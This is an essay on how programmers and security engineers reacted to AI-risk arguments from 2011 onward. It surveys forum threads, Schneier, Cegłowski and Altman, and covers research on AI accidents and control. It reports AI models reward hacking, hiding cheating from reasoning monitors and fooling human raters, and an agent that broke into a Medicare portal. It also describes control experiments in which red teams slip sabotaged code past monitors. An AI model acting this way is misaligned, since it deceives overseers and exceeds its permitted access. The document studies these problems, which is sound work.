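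This calculation assumes that the robot understands what the switch does, can plan around it and loses nothing by trying. No machine before 2014 came close to meeting these conditions, so programmers had never debugged one that did. Malicious software was the closest thing they knew. It could be hard to remove, but only because a person had designed it that way. Robert Morris, for example, had to anticipate the administrators' countermeasure himself before he could program his worm to ignore it.

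Few people in the Hacker News thread took the argument this far. One commenter said that an AI in charge of a paper clip supply chain might, in the extreme case, consume the Earth and the sun, but added that it would not care about its own survival. It may not value survival for its own sake, but it would have the same reason as the milk robot to keep people from switching it off. Another commenter cited Omohundro, but only for the claim that an AI with goals will try to become more intelligent.

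The comparison with bugs therefore explains correctly where a wrong goal comes from, but it makes fixing it seem easier than it is. Engineers can correct a wrong goal by ordinary methods while the machine is still weak, if its behaviour shows them that the goal is wrong.

### Google's training run in 2026

Language models have made part of the 2011 discussion outdated. A current model can infer that someone who asks for milk does not want a robbery, and it could list many of the conditions that the person left out. The 21-year-old was right that a useful AI would have to understand people. But understanding does not guarantee good conduct. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal in June 2026 was also carrying out an ordinary task.

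Training is now the step that carries out instructions literally. Developers give a model tasks, score the results and strengthen whatever produced a high score. A model can sometimes score well by cheating, for example by writing code that detects a test and returns the expected answer, which researchers call reward hacking. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models exploited loopholes in their training environment even when the scoring was correct, and carried the habit over to new tasks. Parnas would probably have said that the environment is part of the specification, so the specification was wrong.

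Clarke's point about scattered values applies more strongly to these systems than to the programs he knew. A neural network has no line of code forbidding cheating that an engineer could find and correct. Developers have to retrain the model and check the result. One way to check is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, because it often contains the plan when a model is going to cheat.

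In October 2026 Google described a small training run in which this check had become less reliable. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its solutions. The run did not contribute to any product (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, LessWrong, 2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
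|---|---|
| Words about cheating in the written reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of cheating in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of cheating that the model did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Cheating seems to have increased under the penalty, though anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. If the signs of cheating are a fair measure of how much there was, then for every 100 cases at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the reasoning did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the scoring could not take the reasoning into account, and mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention cheating less often. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise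 what a model writes in its reasoning.

Anthropic made the same mistake as Google. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that the company exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of episodes, at least its second such accident. Both companies employ specialists in this problem and still made the mistake by accident, which suggests that it doesn't take severe negligence to give a machine the wrong purpose.

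Google's developers wanted less cheating, but the penalty also fell on admissions of cheating, and training reduced the admissions. Training weakens whatever behavior is penalized, so this could have happened without the model planning to deceive anyone. The run is therefore good evidence for the practitioners' account of incomplete instructions, but only weak evidence for instrumental convergence, because nothing in it shows a machine protecting a goal. It is still a problem for anyone who hopes to treat wrong goals as bugs, because the attempted repair left the fault in place and made it harder to see, without the model having to resist correction.

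## How practitioners received the standard argument

The Hacker News users who argued about stolen milk in 2011 were responding to an essay from LessWrong. By 2013 the same ideas were appearing in magazines and popular books, so a programmer could come across them without having read Yudkowsky. That year, the institute he had co-founded began to borrow from security engineers.

### Two MetaFilter threads

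On 27 February 2013 a MetaFilter member posted *Is artificial intelligence more a threat to humanity than an asteroid?* (2013), which linked to an article about Bostrom's institute in Oxford and its work on human extinction. On 7 December another thread, *Our Final Invention* (2013), discussed an article by Greg Scoblete about James Barrat's book of the same name. Barrat, a documentary maker, warned in the book that superintelligent AI could wipe people out. Apart from the jokes, most comments in both threads were sceptical.

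| Objection | Who made it | Step it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| AI has been "thirty years away" for decades | edgeways, aubilenon | Superhuman ability |
| Intelligence is not a quantity that can simply increase | erlking | Superhuman ability |
| Code is too brittle | clvrmnky | Superhuman ability, intelligence explosion |
| Improvement needs new hardware, power and cooling | GrumpyDan, flabdablet | Intelligence explosion |
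| A more intelligent being might see that killing is wrong | koeselitz | Orthogonality |
| A machine would have no wish to survive | koeselitz, carping demon | Instrumental convergence |
| A superintelligence would find better energy sources than ours | Baby_Balrog | Instrumental convergence |
| Climate change and other dangers are more urgent | smoke, Artw | None |
| Companies already behave like this | jeffburdges, dhartung | None |

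Scoblete's article depended on the claim that machines would compete with people for energy, so its readers, unlike Lanier and Szabo, could hardly ignore a machine's goals.

The remark by edgeways about thirty years received 28 favourites, more than any other comment in the December thread. A run of failed forecasts is a good reason to distrust the next one, but weak evidence that the predicted event will never happen. In the same thread, clockzero called an intelligence explosion "utter fantasy", especially because computers were so bad at writing programs, which was true in 2013 but no longer is.

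GrumpyDan argued that faster machines would need new hardware, and that people would have to assemble it. The user roystgnr answered with the history of one kind of physics simulation. Over about two decades, better hardware had made it roughly 300 times as fast, and better algorithms had made it more than 1,000 times as fast again. (The comment credits hardware with both gains, but its next lines make clear that the second came from algorithms.) Better algorithms could therefore improve a machine a great deal without new hardware, but people found the ones in this example, so it doesn't show that a machine could find them.

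The most useful exchange was between two people who said they wrote programs for a living. koeselitz insisted that computers had only ever done what their programmers told them to do. If IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had killed the audience with a laser, koeselitz argued, its programmers would have been negligent. Programmers could prevent a disaster by learning to "not be shitty programmers", and a program whose results its author could not predict was bad by definition. Flunkie replied that programmers write such programs on purpose. Such a program might generate algorithms, test them on a problem and use the results to design better ones. Flunkie's point was that the program does what its author intended, even though the author has no idea what it will come up with.

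Flunkie's description fits today's neural networks well, and no competent developer claims to predict everything they will do. koeselitz could still blame people for the results, but that wouldn't make the results safer.

roystgnr also explained orthogonality and instrumental convergence without using either name, and compared a machine with the wrong goal to a faulty graphics driver or text editor. Those go wrong all the time, and their users restart them or restore a backup. "As far as we know the universe has no backups and no reboot capability."

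This clearly restated the standard argument in the language of people who look after computers. Bostrom and Omohundro had published the same reasoning years earlier, so the restatement isn't independent support for the argument. The February thread is even weaker evidence of what practitioners thought, because nobody in it mentioned having a technical job.

### The security mindset

Security engineers would have found koeselitz's advice inadequate, because good programmers also overlook things. Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card to send to the manufacturer for the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested to learn that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address he gave it. He wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security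 professionals think about how to make them fail.

Several engineers objected in the comments that they thought about failure constantly. One, vvpete, gave the example of choosing a bolt weak enough to break before an expensive casting does. Pat Cahalan answered that engineers mostly consider unintelligent failures, such as a flood under a building or lightning on a power line, while security professionals consider failures that somebody causes deliberately. Cahalan added that it is often better to listen to the engineer, because accidents are far more common than attacks.

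Cahalan's distinction matters for AI because a machine that searches for the best way to reach a goal can find flaws that chance would almost never reveal. Suppose that one possible action in a million exploits a mistake in the rule that scores a machine's work. A machine that takes 1,000 actions at random has about a 0.1% chance of taking such an action. A machine that examines a million random possibilities has about a 63% chance of finding one, and it will choose that action if it scores best. The scoring rule then fails as it would under attack, even though there is no attacker.

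In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), recommended Schneier's habit to people working on AI safety. In MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*, he complained that they kept asking how a proposal would work instead of how it would fail. His example was a machine that only answers questions in text, the kind that someone in the 2011 Hacker News thread had considered safe. The machine gives the answer it predicts will achieve the result the user asked for. Viliam Bur, a LessWrong user, imagined asking it for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. It replies that the patient will soon die whatever happens, because it predicts that the patient will believe this and commit suicide, which removes the disease at no cost.

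MIRI looked for this way of thinking in the researchers it hired. Much of it transfers easily from security to AI. A designer should assume that a plan has flaws, ask other people to look for them, and not trust a design merely because nobody has broken it yet. Programmers already knew from experience that a system can pass every test its developers thought of and still fail.

The idea of an opponent does not carry over so easily from computer security to AI risk. In the standard argument, the danger comes from the system that the engineers are building. In *AI safety mindset*, an article last updated in 2017, Yudkowsky contrasted defending a system against adversaries who already exist with building a machine that does not become an adversary. A firewall is therefore a poor model for the main task in AI safety, though it may help if that task fails.

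In August 2014 MIRI published an account of AI safety in terms that software engineers used, such as verification and requirements. MIRI warned that the ordinary categories of software failure leave out a machine that makes itself look safer than it is in order to pass an inspection. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine had also passed its maker's checks, but it could not detect that it was being checked.

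Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, rejected most of the comparison between machine learning and computer security in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argued that machine learning resembles security no more than most fields do, and that parents don't raise children by imagining attackers. A system in training is less exposed to adversaries than a computer on a network, although people may attack it once it is in use.

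Pope was right that training is not a hostile intelligence, so engineers who treat every surprise as a plot will misunderstand it. But flaws can matter even without an enemy. In Google's 2026 training run, for example, a misplaced penalty made cheating harder to see, without any sign that the model had planned it. The habit of looking for flaws in a scoring rule would have helped there, but assuming an opponent would have added little.

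### Schell and Eckersley on preparing early

Muehlhauser also wanted to know whether security engineers had ever prepared for a danger ten or twenty years away. In June 2014 he asked Roger Schell, a retired Air Force colonel and the founding deputy director of the National Computer Security Center. Their exchange, MIRI's *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (2014), does not mention AI.

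Muehlhauser suggested the "confinement problem" as an example of a security problem named long before anyone was known to have exploited it in an attack. The problem is how to stop a program from leaking the data it works with, and Butler Lampson named it in 1973. Schell agreed with the example and said the work had started even earlier. A 1970 report for the military had described the difficulty of keeping secrets on a computer shared by people with different clearances. In 1972, a panel set out a research programme that its members expected to take a decade or two.

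Schell could think of few other cases of security work done well before it was needed. The designers of Multics, an operating system begun in the 1960s, made security central to shared computing decades before businesses needed it. Intel then built similar protections into its processors when transistors were still scarce, but hardly any operating systems used them. Neither investment paid off well. Schell blamed companies that reward executives for quick returns, and a government that lost interest after the Cold War. He also thought some people preferred insecure computers, including security companies that earn money from flaws, intelligence agencies that use flaws to spy, and researchers who need unsolved problems. Another specialist told MIRI that work usually begins when someone realises that a vulnerability already exists.

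MIRI's August 2014 article cited Schell's examples as a reason to hope that early work on AI safety could succeed. Schell had been gloomier, saying that even in the few cases he knew, the results were not notable for meeting the challenge when it arrived. His examples support the claim that people can study a danger decades ahead, but they give little reason to expect that companies will use the research.

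By the following summer Muehlhauser had moved to the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder investigating risks from advanced AI. He asked Peter Eckersley, chief computer scientist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, which security research would matter more as AI improved. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), Eckersley expected attackers to learn to fool AI systems much as con artists fool an employee into handing over a password. He recommended "fuzzers", tools that feed a program huge numbers of artificial inputs to find the ones it handles badly.

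He worried more about AI in power grids than in stock markets, where traders were used to opponents and had long experience with crude automation. After a sniper attacked a Californian electrical substation in 2013, repairs had taken 27 days. He also doubted that anyone could be confident in a complex AI system without a lot of work, since even the fairly simple autopilot software on passenger jets had taken extraordinary effort. Researchers might need to study a system for years before using it if they had to start afresh each time, or only for months if they found general methods. Either way, the system would run on insecure hardware, and its developers had more reason to be first than to be careful.

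Most of this could have come from RISKS in the 1980s. Eckersley described the danger of relying on unreliable software for important tasks when people might attack it, and none of his recommendations depended on a machine having goals of its own. His forecast about fooling AI systems was a good one. Attackers now hide instructions for language models in web pages and e-mails, a technique called prompt injection, and developers have not found a complete defence.

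### Hobbyists and Slashdot readers after Bostrom's book

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. On 19 August, a member of a forum run by Parallax, a company that makes small programmable controllers for hobbyists and engineers, posted a link to an interview-based article about the book. The thread, *Oxford professor thinks artificial intelligence will destroy us all* (Czapala, 2014), dealt more with the headline than with Bostrom's reasoning. The first person to reply wrote that most Oxford residents considered such professors "wazzocks", a British word for idiots.

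That came from a member called Heater, who later theorized that the superintelligence already existed as the internet, with people as its cells, and that it would not kill the parts it was made of. Another member, mklrobo, described a home-made system of 256 cooperating programs that ran from a disk, with low-level inhibitors "following the three laws of Robotics", which come from Asimov's fiction.

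The member potatohead thought a conscious machine would be as hard to trust as a psychopath, because people would share no basis for understanding it. ValeT expected such a machine to think of survival as soon as someone turned it on, and to see people as its greatest threat because they could turn it off. This is close to Bostrom's conclusion, but ValeT treated survival as an instinct rather than a means to other goals. The difference affects the remedy, because a designer might hope to leave out a survival instinct but can't leave out goals.

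Slashdot readers were more concerned with the present. On 28 December 2015 the site linked to a *Washington Post* article that suggested worrying about "superstupidity", the failure of complex systems that people depend on. In the discussion, titled *The AI Anxiety*, one reader wrote that anyone who feared being outsmarted by computers had too little experience of Windows and Siri. Lanier had drawn the same reassurance from Windows fifteen years earlier.

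Others thought that bad software made matters worse. One commenter was afraid of automated trading programs, which could bet borrowed money on a single model with no person checking the result. The commenter gave alarming figures for the programs' accuracy and the size of their bets but cited no source. Another predicted that the AI that kills people would come from a cheap outsourcing office rather than a research laboratory, reasoning that companies always hire the cheapest programmers they can find. The comment was contemptuous of programmers in poor countries and wrong about who would build the most capable systems. But this commenter was right to ask how many programmers anywhere could build a bug-free container for an intelligent program that tried to get out.

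One commenter in the thread told a story that didn't involve AI. A customer at a Target store paid for about $60 of goods with a $100 bill. The cashier typed an extra zero, the till showed about $940 in change due, and she began to count it out. The customer had to stop her, and a manager had to explain the mistake. The commenter concluded that machines already rule because people believe whatever machines display. The operator of the Therac-25 had also trusted her screen, with a far worse result.

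Much of the rest of the discussion was an argument about jobs. One reader feared that AI would make the most skilled fifth of workers so productive that nobody would need the others, and several replied that earlier machines had created new work. Readers mostly brought up the standard argument to reject it or to say it could wait. One who put human-level AI at least fifty years away was asked, "Are you willing to bet all of humanity on that?"

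### Altman and Cegłowski

Sam Altman, who had studied computer science at Stanford and was president of Y Combinator in 2015, sided firmly with Bostrom. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everybody.

Like Bostrom, Altman expected AI to be indifferent to humans rather than hostile. People wash their hands, he wrote, because bacteria get in the way, not because they wish bacteria ill. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he had learned that "programs often achieve their fitness function in unpredicted ways", the fitness function being the measure of success that a program is designed to increase. This was the old worry about wrong instructions, and the only part of the essay that drew directly on his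 own programming experience.

Altman ended by criticizing people who agreed that such a machine would be very dangerous but were sure that it was impossible or very far off. He called this "sloppy, dangerous thinking", which was a fair criticism of their certainty. He thought the machine was probably still some way off, but wrote that nobody could have strong opinions about whether it would take ten years or a hundred. That December he helped found OpenAI to build advanced AI, and after that he was no longer observing the field from outside.

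Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, gave the best-known reply at a web developers' conference in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He published the text on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). Unlike most sceptics, he began by setting out the argument's premises: minds exist, they arise from ordinary physics, many kinds are possible, computers can still get much faster, an artificial mind would work at a computer's speed, and it would want to improve itself. He illustrated the result with a robot designed to be funny, which is left alone for a weekend and makes itself so funny that humanity dies laughing.

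He made some of his objections as jokes. He argued that intelligence does not guarantee control over a less intelligent creature, because Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. He also noted that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat a population of emus in the 1930s. The examples show that intelligence has limits, but people still decide where most cats live, and they have driven many other bird species to extinction without trying to.

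Cegłowski's "argument from Slavic pessimism" drew on experience in his trade. "We can't even build a secure webcam," he said, so nobody could expect to give a self-improving machine values that would survive thousands of redesigns. His example was Ethereum, a system for turning contracts into code, where someone had recently exploited a flaw in one contract to take tens of millions of dollars. He read out Yudkowsky's definition of the values a machine should have, which was full of phrases such as "if we knew more, thought faster", and told the audience to write the code. In 2003, Bill Hibbard had made much the same complaint about undefined words.

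People's failure to build secure webcams is a strong argument against Yudkowsky's remedy, but it does not reduce the danger. Bostrom has more reason to worry if people can build a superintelligent machine but cannot build anything securely.

Cegłowski also denied that a brilliant mind could have a goal as simple as making paper clips, and thought such a mind was more likely to write poems about them. He noted that AI was succeeding because researchers trained fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, which left no obvious part for a machine to keep improving. He was right about why AI was progressing, but it kept progressing without such a part.

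In the second half of the talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski compared the believers to visitors in robes who have an excellent argument that a UFO is approaching. He thought a listener who can't refute them may still reasonably decide that they belong to a cult. He saw their beliefs as a religion with a god, a coming judgement, several routes to immortality and a request for money, and like Szabo he distrusted arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous number. He accused technology executives of imitating the superintelligence they feared, and named Altman, who had assigned teams to redesign cities and was working behind the scenes on an election. Cegłowski thought the serious dangers were surveillance, people who use machine learning to exploit others, and carelessness that builds immoral behaviour into automated systems.

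Cegłowski's suspicion of powerful owners still seems justified. Comparing believers in AI risk to a cult can help a listener who has no other way to judge, but it can't show whether a particular machine will cheat. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could test it with the technology of the time. That was largely true of superintelligence in 2016, but ten years later companies could measure how often a model cheats and how often it hides its cheating. In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* still recommended his talk and quoted the line about string theory.

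### Accidents as a research subject

Four months before the Zagreb talk, AI researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues had made part of the subject testable in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and thought people could discuss these productively without bringing in superintelligence. Their main example was a cleaning robot, and several of its problems would have been familiar to practitioners.

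| Problem | What the robot might do | Older case |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | The robot that robs a shop for milk |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess so that it cannot see it | Hibbard's happiness machine and the smiley faces |
| Oversight that costs too much | Throw away a phone because nobody has time to check every item | The emergency room doctor who cannot check a program's advice |
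| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens | The missile shield that nobody could rehearse |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Use office habits on a factory floor | The warning system that mistook the moon for an attack |

AI researchers wrote the paper, and they had reached problems similar to the practitioners' independently, by thinking about machines that learn. Programmers could argue about the robot without deciding whether they believed in a singularity, and researchers could build small versions of each problem and try to solve them.

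In December 2016 OpenAI described a program trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. The next year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs on people's judgements of short video clips. One simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made it look as if it were grasping the object. Its score depended on human judgement, and it had learned to exploit a flaw in that judgement. Companies later used the same basic method to make chatbots helpful.

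Researchers later returned to security engineering, this time treating the AI model itself as a possible attacker. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research published *AI Control*, which asked how to get useful work from a model that might be trying to sabotage it. In their experiments, a capable model wrote code and a weaker, trusted model checked it for planted flaws. People could inspect only a few of the most suspicious pieces. A team playing the attacker tried to get bad code past these checks. The researchers assumed the worst about the model, as Schneier had advised, without claiming that it was hostile, and measured how much harm would get through.

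### What developers tell surveys

Forum threads can't show how common these opinions were, but a 2018 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, gives some indication. In the survey, which the site runs annually, about 73% of developers were more excited by the possibilities of advanced AI than worried about its dangers, and 19% were more worried. Their answers about its most dangerous aspect were divided fairly evenly between algorithms that make important decisions, machines that surpass human intelligence, changing ideas of fairness and the automation of jobs. Almost half thought that the people who create AI were mainly responsible for considering its consequences. The survey allowed only one answer to the question about danger and did not ask how likely a disaster was, so developers who chose machines that surpass human intelligence did not necessarily expect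 them to cause a disaster.

By 2025 most developers had started to use AI tools, and the same survey included questions about them. About 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools' output, and 33% trusted it. Developers were evidently still suspicious of software that seems to work. When asked whether AI threatened their own jobs, 64% said no, down from 68% a year earlier. These figures don't show how many practitioners now accept Bostrom's argument, because a person who distrusts a coding assistant may either fear superintelligence or dismiss it.
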